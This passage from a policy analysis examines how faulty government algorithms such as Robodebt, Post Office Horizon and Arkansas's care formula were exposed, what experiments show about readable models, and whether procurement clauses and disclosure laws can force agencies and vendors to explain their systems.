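None of this depended on anyone reading the program. Outsiders lacked the documents they needed at the time, which were the 2014 legal advice, the comparison with hand-calculated debts and the tribunal's decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, publishing important first-tier appeal decisions and opening business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Opening the rules would probably have helped least, because averaging was public knowledge by early 2017. If the tribunal had published its decisions, every recipient with an averaged debt could have quoted Carney's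 first ruling.

Even publication might not have stopped the scheme. In January 2017, ministers responded to widespread press criticism by defending the scheme and attacking people who complained. They could do this because their critics had no power to stop them.

### Horizon's error log

Britain's state-owned Post Office held postmasters responsible for any shortfall that appeared in their branch accounts. Those accounts came from Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of postmasters for theft or false accounting, and others lost their businesses or savings.

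Fujitsu's engineers recorded Horizon's faults, and workarounds for them, in an internal Known Error Log. In 2010, for example, they were dealing with a fault that made the accounts seen at about 60 branches differ from those held centrally. Notes from a meeting between Fujitsu and Post Office staff include a warning that wider knowledge of the fault might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Nobody had told the lawyers for Seema Misra, a postmaster in Surrey, about the fault when a jury convicted her of theft that October.

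English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence to the contrary. A postmaster could show that her accounts didn't balance, but theft could also explain that. The evidence that could distinguish a computer error from theft was mostly in Fujitsu's files, and she could hardly ask for a particular record without knowing it existed.

In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office did not share this advice with the people it had convicted, and the advice became public only in 2020.

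The postmasters' position improved when 555 of them sued together. They could afford lawyers and a computer expert, and could ask for records covering the whole system rather than one branch. The Post Office resisted disclosing the error log, arguing that it was irrelevant and belonged to Fujitsu. The Post Office had said for years that nobody could alter branch accounts remotely, but during the case it had to concede that Fujitsu could.

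High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled in December 2019 that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, partly because the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew. The public inquiry's first report, in 2025, found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early system could make errors, while the organization "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate.

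Horizon was much more complicated than Robodebt, and the complexity of its code made it harder to prove which fault had caused which loss. Experts on each side spent months going through the records. But the log contained engineers' own descriptions of the faults, which another engineer could read. Postmasters waited nearly two decades to see the log because of institutional secrecy.

### Why agencies cancelled 61 systems

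Two scandals are too few to show what usually ends a faulty system. Redden and colleagues, whose study was introduced earlier, looked for cancelled or paused systems in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly during 2020. They found 61 cases and recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to each decision. They examined 12 of the cases in more detail, interviewing 23 people.

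| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Agency doubted the system's effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

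The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so cancellation usually had more than one cause. Of the 31 systems that agencies cancelled after putting them into use, 17 had drawn critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

Agencies' own doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor. This is more encouraging than Robodebt, where the department should have had overwhelming doubts, and it suggests that some officials do act on bad results. But an agency may prefer to call a system ineffective rather than unlawful. Many of the systems were also unlike a benefits calculator. Just over half were in policing and law, including 16 cases in which agencies stopped using facial recognition or banned it. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council votes for such bans, not lawsuits.

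A larger problem is that the study includes only cancelled or paused systems. If reporters had also investigated about 40 percent of the systems that survived, the 24 cases in the table would be no evidence that media coverage made cancellation more likely. Redden and colleagues did not compare cancelled systems with surviving ones, and did not set out to. They also did not compare hand-coded systems with learned models.

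### Seven factors in 40 campaigns

Johnson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by including campaigns that had failed. They drew cases from incident databases, research papers, web searches and conversations with experts, then used public records and news reports to build a timeline for each of 40 algorithms. Owners had abandoned 24 of them, and 16 were still in use. By comparing quick endings with slow ones, the researchers arrived at seven factors that affected whether owners abandoned an algorithm and how long that took.

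| Factor | Pattern in the 40 campaigns | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Consumer products fell faster than systems used on people who might not know about them | Many recipients did not know how the department had calculated their debts |
| Stated purpose | Some campaigns succeeded by challenging an openly stated goal | The government advertised the savings |
| Dependence | Stand-alone products were easier to drop | The budget counted on the savings, though staff had previously reviewed files by hand |
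| Public notice | Early notice sometimes ended a system before it did harm | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
| Access for testing | Independent audits were very effective, but critics often lacked access | The department kept its own test results internal |
| Visible criticism | Press coverage often sped up the end | Coverage was heavy by January 2017, but averaging continued |
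| Oversight and law | New bans worked faster than court cases under existing law | The Ombudsman accepted misleading assurances, and court cases came late |

Heavy press coverage did not end Robodebt quickly, but Oregon moved to drop its child-welfare tool within weeks of a critical story. The story may not have been the cause. An agency can probably give up a pilot more easily than a programme whose savings are already counted in the national budget.

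The 40 cases included both hand-coded and learned systems. That distinction is not among the seven factors, but it could still matter. Johnson and colleagues chose cases that had enough public documentation and covered a range of fields, and they looked for recurring themes rather than running a statistical test, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, they were looking for explanations of any kind, and public notice and access for testing stood out.

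They also found that agencies took years to give up systems when courts had to force them. In Idaho, the lawyers who challenged the disability-budget formula spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. At the $200 an hour that Legal Aid requested in Arkansas, those hours would be worth about $400,000.

### Missouri tested its formula first

Missouri and Arkansas both wanted to decide on Medicaid home care with a formula based on nurses' assessments. Unlike Arkansas, Missouri announced its plan in advance, which gave legal-aid groups and researchers time to estimate the formula's effects from the assessments of 1,200 patients.

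The two formulas did similar jobs in the same federal programme, so the difference in notice stands out. The size of Missouri's test also mattered. A random sample of 1,200 patients would have been enough to estimate the share losing care to within about three percentage points. Missouri's sample was not random, because the test depended on patients' consent and nurses' cooperation, but even a fairly unrepresentative sample would have revealed cuts on the scale of Arkansas's, which affected nearly half of recipients.

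The test's effect is harder to establish. Johnson and colleagues use Missouri as their example of early notice, but the estimate does not prove that Missourians kept care they would otherwise have lost. Missouri's critics may also have owed some of their speed to lessons from the earlier litigation in Arkansas. Early notice clearly gave them evidence of the formula's effects before anyone had to live with them, and they got that evidence without a court order.

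### Did readable rules make the final proof quicker?

A defender of readable systems could reply that readability can only be tested once outsiders have access, and these delays came earlier. After outsiders got access, readable rules let them prove the error quickly and conclusively, which might be much harder with a learned model.

In Arkansas, one hand calculation was enough to make the state admit its mistake. In Australia, a payslip was often enough to show that an averaged debt was wrong, and the Solicitor-General could compare the rule with the statute. If a learned model had produced Lena's debt, the department could have argued that she was an unlucky exception in a system that was usually right. It could not argue that about the averaging rule, because the rule used the wrong measure of income for everyone.

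But the final proof was a small part of the work. Although Idaho's formula was readable, the lawyers' time was still worth far more than the experts' fees. Human Services had its comparison with hand-calculated debts before Robodebt started, so a quicker proof could not have ended the scheme sooner. Horizon supports this reply least, because experts needed months with the error records even though its rules were hand-coded.

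An error can also be proved quickly without readable rules. A model used by Illinois's child-welfare agency rated thousands of children as almost certain to die or be seriously hurt, and the agency's director did not need to trace how it produced those ratings to see that they were wrong. Readable rules help most when the dispute is about whether a rule follows the law, and less when it is about whether predictions come true. In both cases, they help only once somebody has the evidence and the authority to make the agency respond to it.

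## Does being able to read a system help people find its errors?

The disputes over Robodebt, Horizon and Arkansas's formula cannot show whether readable rules help people find errors, because the critics differed in access, money and legal help as well as in what they could read. An experiment can keep the first three equal by giving everyone the same system and showing only some of them how it works.

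### Pricing apartments with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four such experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side after seeing a linear model's estimate. One version of the model used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its estimate, and each of these groups was split evenly between the two versions. Both versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from what the screen showed.

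In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised pricing ten apartments, learning after each one what it had sold for. They then priced twelve more without being told the results. The last two were unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and an invented one with three. A third bathroom adds little to a home for one or two people, but the model did not account for the number of bedrooms per bathroom. It priced the invented apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom.

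People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates, so they understood it. Yet on the ordinary apartments they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw only a price from the eight-input version, although most would have done better by accepting them. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. They also made larger errors on the two-bathroom apartment, which had a real sale price to compare with. A fifth group, who had no model, did better on that apartment than the four groups that had one.

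A second experiment, with 750 people and prices reduced to ordinary American levels, gave much the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were so busy with the numbers on the screen that they overlooked the strange apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights did no harm. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the message, but the difference essentially disappeared when the message was shown.

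The model's fault was an omission, which may be why displaying its weights did not help. The weights were not wrong in themselves, and readers had to think of the bedrooms unprompted. But the researchers found the fault by reading those weights, which showed them that the model would overvalue the three-bathroom apartment they designed for the test. They note that a black-box model would have been harder to examine. Reading the formula therefore helped people who were looking for its weaknesses, as an auditor would, but not people who were using it to price one apartment after another, which is closer to a caseworker's job. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so caseworkers might do better, but they also have less time for each file.

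### Why later experiments disagree

Most later research has tested explanations that accompany an AI's answer, a looser kind of readability. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. Explanations improved people's decisions by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the AI's answer alone, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the explanations came from a separate method applied to a finished model, so the result applies more to that practice than to glass-box models.

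A small average effect can hide large differences between tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with answers from an AI that was wrong on four questions out of ten. When the AI was wrong, students who saw only its answer found the right one 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent for students who also read its reasons. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, the group that read the AI's reasons found the right answer in only 16.2 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong. This was the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

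The most likely explanation is that readers could check the reasons more easily in one task than in the other. A student can compare a logic question with an argument about it line by line because both are in words, but to check a verbal account of a visual puzzle, she has to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues offer this as one possibility, but they used a different AI for each task, which may also have affected the results. In another of their experiments, 27 people saw an AI's answer to each visual puzzle and then its explanation. The explanation made them more confident, while their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 percent.

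People seem to value material they can check an answer against more than an explanation of how the AI reached it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants found the source documents more useful than any other information, and 64 percent opened both documents for every claim. They still followed 32 to 39 percent of the AI's wrong advice, depending on the kind of explanation they got. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice errors planted in an AI's written reasoning. Participants most often missed omitted steps, and those who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as if its reasoning had been sound.

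Practice on the model's mistakes may matter too. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from an explainable boosting machine, the kind of glass-box model Amsterdam used. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made errors such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Participants saw a curve for each input and practised on 16 cases, seeing the true number after each. The model was badly wrong on half of these cases. On new cases, participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. When asked to choose which range of an input the model handled badly, they were right about 33 percent of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing.

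That is the clearest sign of people finding errors in a readable model, but everyone in the experiment saw the curves. They might have done as well without them, through practice alone or because they knew that few people like cycling in strong wind. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) included a comparison group in a similar bicycle task. People who saw the model's workings had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

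*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effect of practice across 74 earlier studies. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. When people got both explanations and the right answers, the combination tended to do better than either alone, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. Only ten of the studies gave people the right answers, and none compared those people with otherwise identical people who didn't get them. The pattern is still a reason for concern in public agencies, where staff often never find out whether a claim they refused was genuine.

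The order of work also matters. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight sleep specialists mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. When the specialists marked the recordings first and then used the AI as a check, their results were about 30 percent better with a version that showed its reasons than with one that did not, though they also took longer. The sample was small, and the researchers judged the specialists by the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI. But the result fits the third apartment experiment, in which the formula did not distract people who had already formed a view. An agency could cheaply use the same order by hiding a score until the caseworker has recorded her own opinion.

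### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that agencies should not rely on explanations of black-box models when the stakes are high. A separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, she reasons, because if it always matched the model, the agency could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time misdescribes it for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. An explanation can also match every prediction and still give the wrong reasons, as a statistical imitation of COMPAS can.

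A readable model does not need a separate explanation, and Rudin thinks it is rarely less accurate than an unreadable one when the data consists of meaningful facts such as age or income. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, different methods varied by at most 1 percent in accuracy on the same data. Being able to interpret the results let the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those improved the predictions much more than switching methods did. The most accurate models they ended up with were short.

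Rudin also points out that clerks have more chances to make mistakes with complicated models. COMPAS has more than 130 questions. If a clerk mistypes 1 percent of answers, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73 percent. For a rule that needs only a person's age, sex and number of past offences, it is about 3 percent. This comparison overstates the short rule's advantage, since the violence score uses at most 26 of those answers. The chance of at least one mistake in 26 is about 23 percent, which is still high for a score that may influence whether someone goes to jail.

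Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black-box model, but she had not encountered one. The best evidence against relying on her remedy comes from the apartment experiments, where showing people a two-input formula, the sort of model she recommends, made them worse at catching its large mistake. An agency that replaces a black-box model with a short formula therefore cannot assume that its staff will notice errors.

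This reply does not refute most of her argument. The "black box" groups had the same linear formula, but hidden, so the experiments compared two displays and did not show that a real black-box model would be safer. Her electricity example is about the people who build and repair a model, and the apartment researchers' own use of the weights supports her on that point. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also list reasons to prefer readable models, such as letting policymakers confirm that a sentencing model does not use race. For a benefits agency with ordinary records, a readable model seems the better choice if it is about as accurate, mainly because it helps auditors and programmers, but the agency would still have to test it.

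### Testing a benefits tool against the law

Pennsylvania has a website called "Do I Qualify?" where people enter their household's details and learn whether they could probably get food assistance, cash assistance, health coverage, school meals or subsidized child care. The answer is only advice, and a family that gets a wrong one has no official decision to appeal. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, asked the state for the website's source code, and the state refused. They tested it from outside in four steps:

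1. They built 68,983 realistic households, mostly from Pennsylvania's census survey records, and estimated the few facts the survey lacked.
2. A program typed each household into the website and saved the answers.
3. A researcher trained in both law and computer science read the statutes and policy manuals and wrote the eligibility rules as a separate program.
4. They compared the two sets of answers and looked for what the mismatched households had in common.

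Civio's calculator for the Spanish electricity discount worked on the same principle, but it relied on real applicants to bring their cases. Escher and Banovic could test tens of thousands of families without anyone first losing a benefit.

One test family shows how a mismatch leads to a particular fault. The parents earn $39,000 a year between them, their 16-year-old son earns $5,000, and his 11-year-old brother has no job. The income limit for food assistance for a family of four was $41,200. State rules leave out the earnings of a child aged 17 or under who goes to school and lives with a parent.

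| | Under the rules | On the website |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' earnings | $39,000 | $39,000 |
| Son's earnings counted | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $39,000 | $44,000 |
| Compared with $41,200 | Below | Above |
| Answer | Eligible | Not eligible |

The middle lines of the website's column are an inference, because the researchers saw only its answer. To check the inference, one of them entered the family again with the son's earnings set to zero, varying one input as Lighthouse did in Rotterdam. The website now showed the family as eligible, so it had evidently been counting the boy's wages.

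Of all the households, the website classified 21,071 as eligible for food assistance. A strict version of the researchers' rules identified those same households and 497 more. A looser version, which allowed for deductions the website never asked about, identified 26,945. For school meals, the website's errors were mostly wrongful approvals. It accepted 939 households that the researchers' program rejected, including a family of five with an income of $828,500, when the limit was $55,815.

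The website's results were worst for subsidized child care. Under the strictest reading of the rules, 3,198 of the 68,983 households qualified, but the website listed all of them as ineligible. To check that their own program was not at fault, the researchers entered ten of the eligible households by hand and got the same result each time. The study did not follow actual users, so we don't know how many real parents gave up because of this.

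### Race and tax audits

A test can also look for a pattern in real decisions. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024; first released in January 2023) examined how often the IRS audits Black taxpayers. The IRS does not use race to select returns or ask taxpayers for it, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, they checked these estimates against voter records from North Carolina, where people had stated their race when registering.

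The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, a range given because researchers could only estimate race. The difference was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*. These figures imply roughly 12 to 16 audits per thousand Black taxpayers, compared with 3 or 4 per thousand others.

Much of the gap came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. The IRS audits these claims heavily, but that only partly explains the gap. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Black taxpayers made 21 percent of the claims and received 43 percent of the audits, which means they were audited at nearly three times the rate of other claimants. CSSP, an American social-policy organization, says that differences in income, family size or under-reported tax did not account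 for the disparity.

The way the program selected returns helped explain the racial disparity in audits. Americans for Tax Fairness' *Disproportionate IRS Auditing of Black Taxpayers Shows Importance of Expanded Enforcement* describes a system that picked returns likely to contain an error, without giving enough weight to the amount of money involved. Suppose one return has a 60 percent chance of a $500 error and another has a 20 percent chance of a $10,000 error. A program that ranks returns by the chance of an error picks the first, with an expected loss of $300. A program that ranks them by expected loss picks the second, at $2,000. Both rules are easy to read and neither mentions race, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect either one before someone counted the audits by race.

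The IRS largely accepted the finding. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's early research supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at a higher rate. That September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits of people claiming this and similar credits, and changes to how the agency chose whom to audit. Eight months is a quick response compared with most secret systems, but a second count of the audits would be stronger evidence of a correction than an announcement.

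### What a test needs, and what it can miss

The Pennsylvania test depended on knowing the right answers, and official documents do not always give them. The state's cash-assistance manual still described a programme that had ended in August 2019. If the researchers had followed the manual when writing their own program, they would have recorded correct refusals as errors. Where a rule calls for judgment, such as whether a claimant meant to deceive, two careful lawyers may write different programs, and neither program can be used to check the other.

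No law sets the share of tax audits that should fall on Black taxpayers, so the audit study had to compare the racial gap in audit rates with evidence of who had actually under-reported their tax. Without that evidence, the IRS could have replied that it was auditing the people who owed the most. Outsiders can rarely get such evidence, and an agency that has never recorded race may not be able to count its own audits by race.

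Testing with a realistic sample of households can also miss faults that affect only rare ones. If a fault affects one household in 100,000, a random sample of 68,983 has about an even chance of containing none of them. The Pennsylvania test nearly missed a fault affecting families with foster children for this reason. Only 16 households in the sample depended on the rule that foster children get free school meals whatever the family's income, and the website got all 16 wrong because it had no question about fostering.

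A test also doesn't always reveal the cause of an error. The food-assistance mistakes had a pattern that pointed to teenagers' wages, but a website that refuses child care to everyone gives no pattern to work from. Escher and Banovic acknowledge that an auditor with the source code could check far more cases and inspect each rule directly. The auditor would also know from their test to start with child care.

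## Can purchase contracts and disclosure laws make agencies and vendors show how a system works?

Purchase contracts and disclosure laws can reduce secrecy and ensure that records exist, but they help less with models that nobody can understand. Most contract clauses also help only if the agency uses its rights against the vendor, and it has little reason to do so unless it suspects a problem.

A freedom-of-information request covers only the records an agency holds. If a vendor built the system, the agency may hold little more than a contract and a user manual. The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested this in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They filed 42 records requests in 23 American states about six prediction programs, including Rapid Safety Feedback, the child-welfare model that Illinois dropped in 2017. They wanted to know what policy choices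 each program involved and how well it worked. People can usually learn both without seeing the code.

Almost none of the replies showed how the agency's system worked. Many agencies had no relevant records. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sent both its model, including the factors and their weights, and a substantial account of how its designers had developed it. University researchers had built the model for the county, which owned it.

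Vendors' trade-secret claims blocked some requests, but Brauneis and Goodman thought missing records were a bigger obstacle. Agencies had not written down what they wanted a program to achieve or how they had checked it, and their contracts did not require vendors to explain how they had developed it. An agency that fails to produce such records may not be hiding them, because they may not exist. American records laws generally do not require an agency to create a document to answer a request, so a stronger disclosure law would not have helped much. The agency has to ask for the records before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

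### Amsterdam's three kinds of transparency

Amsterdam wrote standard contract clauses for this purpose. In a European Commission (2021) webinar, the lawyer Jeroen Naves said the city needed them because the highest Dutch administrative court had ruled that public bodies must be able to explain how an algorithm reached a result. A city that buys its software needs the vendor's help to do that.

The clauses also exist in a version for all Dutch municipalities, *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen*, with the same definitions. They cover software that a municipality uses to make or prepare decisions or to investigate fraud, and they separate three kinds of information:

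- Procedural transparency covers the system's purpose, the designers' choices and assumptions, the categories of data, the risks they found and who took part. The vendor must supply this on request, and the municipality may publish it.
- Technical transparency covers the source code, the training data, the reasons for choosing a particular model, and its performance. The municipality may ask for this only for an audit. It must normally keep business secrets confidential and destroy them afterwards.
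- Explainability means saying why the system reached a particular result, including the main factors and what would have to change in the input to get a different one. The vendor must also supply whatever technical information an appeal requires, and the municipality may publish it.

*Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, an article promoting the clauses, calls this separation their main novelty. Many companies regard source code as their "secret sauce", so the clauses let a vendor give it to an independent auditor instead of the municipality, if the vendor pays the extra cost. Cofone and Strandburg's idea of different disclosures for different audiences is similar. If information falls under two of the headings, the municipality can choose whichever terms suit it better. For example, a weight in a formula is technical information, but a claimant may still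 get to see it if she needs it for her appeal.

The clauses deal mainly with secrecy and missing records, but they also address inscrutable models somewhat, because the vendor must deliver an explanation during the contract, not just try to. A vendor whose model combines five hundred decision trees could probably comply by changing one input at a time and reporting which changes would have altered the result. The claimant would then have something to dispute, although nobody would understand the whole model.

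The clauses bind a vendor only once they are in a signed contract, and they give residents no rights of their own. A municipality may publish what it receives, but the contract does not require it to.

### The explanation clause in Arkansas

Suppose the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) had put the Dutch explanation clause into its contract for the care-hours software and asked for an explanation each time it cut someone's hours.

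| Problem in Arkansas | Would the explanations have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Recipients did not know that a formula set their hours | Yes, if DHS passed them on |
| A nurse recorded the wrong score | Yes, if that score affected the result |
| The program miscoded cerebral palsy | Probably, if the vendor produced the explanations by running the program |
| The program left out diabetes | Probably not |
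| The state gave some groups too few hours | No |

Mr Reed, the invented recipient, would have learned that scoring 3 rather than 4 for cleaning himself had reduced his care by nine hours a week. If he needed extensive help with this, he could have said so at his appeal. A letter with only the method's overall result, that he needed less care, would have given him nothing to argue about.

A woman with cerebral palsy might have noticed that her explanation left the condition out, or that changing it didn't affect her hours in a sensible way. A man with diabetes would have been less likely to notice a problem, because an explanation lists the factors that counted and he would not have known that diabetes was supposed to be one. The procedural clause might have helped in his case because it covers the designers' choices. DHS could have found out which version of the method the vendor had used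 and asked Brant Fries, who designed the method, whether it was the right one.

All of this assumes that the vendor explained what its program actually did. If it had based the explanations on the published flowchart, they would have described the correct method and concealed both software faults. The Dutch clauses allow a yearly audit, which could have revealed the faults by checking the program against hand-worked cases.

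The explanations could not have shown whether Mr Reed's group got enough hours. The state chose how many hours the group got, and a clause that binds only the vendor does not require an agency to keep the data behind its own decisions. DHS would also have had to use the clause, and it had little reason to request explanations that would help people appeal its decisions.

### The European model clauses

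The Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) started from Amsterdam's terms. The current version for high-risk systems is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding and mentions a second template for other AI systems. The clauses also carry a disclaimer that they are not an official position of the Commission.

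The high-risk version deals with missing records better than Amsterdam's, because the vendor must hand over technical documentation on delivery without being asked. The documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the sources of the training data, and the system's accuracy for particular groups. It also includes test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. It must let the agency or a third party check whether the system meets the contract. The vendor must also keep the system's automatic logs and hand them over when the contract ends. With these records, an agency could answer most of the questions Brauneis and Goodman asked.

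The European version is weaker on secrecy than Amsterdam's. It marks three terms as optional: the duty to explain individual decisions, the duty to provide source code for that purpose, and the agency's right to put the documentation in a public register. Amsterdam requires procedural transparency in every purchase and explanations where relevant. A European buyer can delete the optional terms under pressure from a vendor and still truthfully say it used the model clauses. The duty to cooperate with audits is not optional, and the agency may publish an audit's conclusions.

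The template can also cover hand-coded software, because the buyer may list an algorithmic system that does not legally count as AI. An agency buying a benefits calculator can therefore ask for the test reports without first deciding whether the calculator is AI.

The main criticism of the clauses is that they leave the hard parts to the buyer. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells points out that the annex where the parties set the required accuracy is blank and the annex on security and robustness is nearly blank. He expects that most public buyers will lack the skill to fill them in and will accept what the vendor proposes, while the few who can hardly need a template. He also fears that officials who use the clauses will think they have dealt with the risks. He would rather have an independent authority approve purchases of AI.

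The accuracy standard written into the blank annex can determine whether a program passes. Suppose the imaginary town's contract requires its heating-allowance program to be right at least 90 percent of the time. The program that wrongly refused 20 percent of eligible recent arrivals would pass, because it was right 91 percent of the time overall. If the contract instead allowed the program to wrongly refuse no more than 5 percent of eligible applicants in any group, the program would fail and the vendor would have to repair it. A vendor is unlikely to suggest the second standard, and a small town may not think of it.

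The criticism is less convincing for records, because the annex on technical documentation is a long and fairly specific list. The clauses could therefore be quite useful to an auditor even if the buyer has specified the accuracy level poorly.

### American federal purchasing rules

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the head of the White House budget office known as M-25-22, governs how federal agencies buy AI. It applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts that they renew or extend after that. It exempts the intelligence agencies and national security systems, and it does not bind the states, which run programmes such as Medicaid home care.

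Agencies must have contract terms that specify who owns what, and processes that preserve their access to the parts they need to run and monitor a system. Where practicable, they should see a product tested in conditions close to those in which they will use it. The memorandum only "encourages" agencies to prioritize getting documentation that would make a system transparent or explainable, where appropriate. It therefore does more to reduce dependence on one vendor than to reduce secrecy. The public does not receive what agencies obtain, and even the planned online collection of useful contract language is for federal staff only.

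A companion memorandum, M-25-21, sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the main basis for a decision about someone's access to government services. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies must publicly disclose any waiver they grant for a noncompliant high-impact system, so outsiders can at least find out that the exception exists.

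The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, then drafted a binding clause in March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was to go into all GSA contracts for AI capabilities. It would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used in doing the work, as Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains. It would also have overridden a vendor's own licence terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

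Vendors objected, and in June GSA published a narrower draft. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a clause about protecting government data in large language models. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists a trade-secret exemption from the duty to provide documentation. The clause was still a proposal in July. As drafted, it would not apply to a fraud model like Rotterdam's or to a benefits formula, and a vendor could use the exemption to withhold the kind of record that Brauneis and Goodman could not get.

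### Cost and competition

Vendors argue that such terms raise prices and leave agencies with fewer bidders. Writing and updating documentation takes skilled work, and the Dutch clauses mostly forbid vendors from charging extra for it during the contract, so vendors have reason to include the cost in their price.

The effect on competition may be more serious, because much of the cost is the same however many customers a vendor has. Suppose a full set of documents costs 60,000 to prepare. A company that sells its system to 60 towns has to recover 1,000 from each, but a new company with three customers has to recover 20,000 from each. The rule could then give an advantage to the large company it was meant to control.

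Missing documentation also reduces competition later. If only the original vendor knows how a system works, no one else can bid to maintain or replace it, and the agency has to accept that vendor's price. The American memorandum was written with this danger in mind. A careful vendor would also do some of the required work anyway. An agency should not want to buy a benefits program from a company that has never tested it on different groups of claimants, even though the company saves money by not writing the test report.

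Standard clauses probably reduce the burden, because a vendor can prepare one set of documents for many buyers. A buyer can also ask for less transparency when less is at stake, and Naves advised public bodies to decide case by case how much to require. For example, an agency has little reason to argue over the source code of a program that schedules rubbish collection. Audits are a separate expense. Under both the Dutch and the European clauses, the agency pays for the auditor and normally for the vendor's time, but the vendor is not paid if the audit finds that it broke the contract. A poor agency may therefore never use its right to an audit. It could reduce the cost by auditing a few dozen decisions before it pays for a review of the code.

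### Laws that require disclosure directly

A law can give rights to the public or the person affected, so they do not have to wait for the agency to enforce its contract.

| Rule | What must be shown | To whom | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk tools | The records used to build and validate the tool, and the calculation of a defendant's own score | The public, and the defendant for her own score | State law |
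| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | An impact assessment, notice that a system is in use, and an explanation of the decision | The public and the person affected | Policy that binds federal departments |
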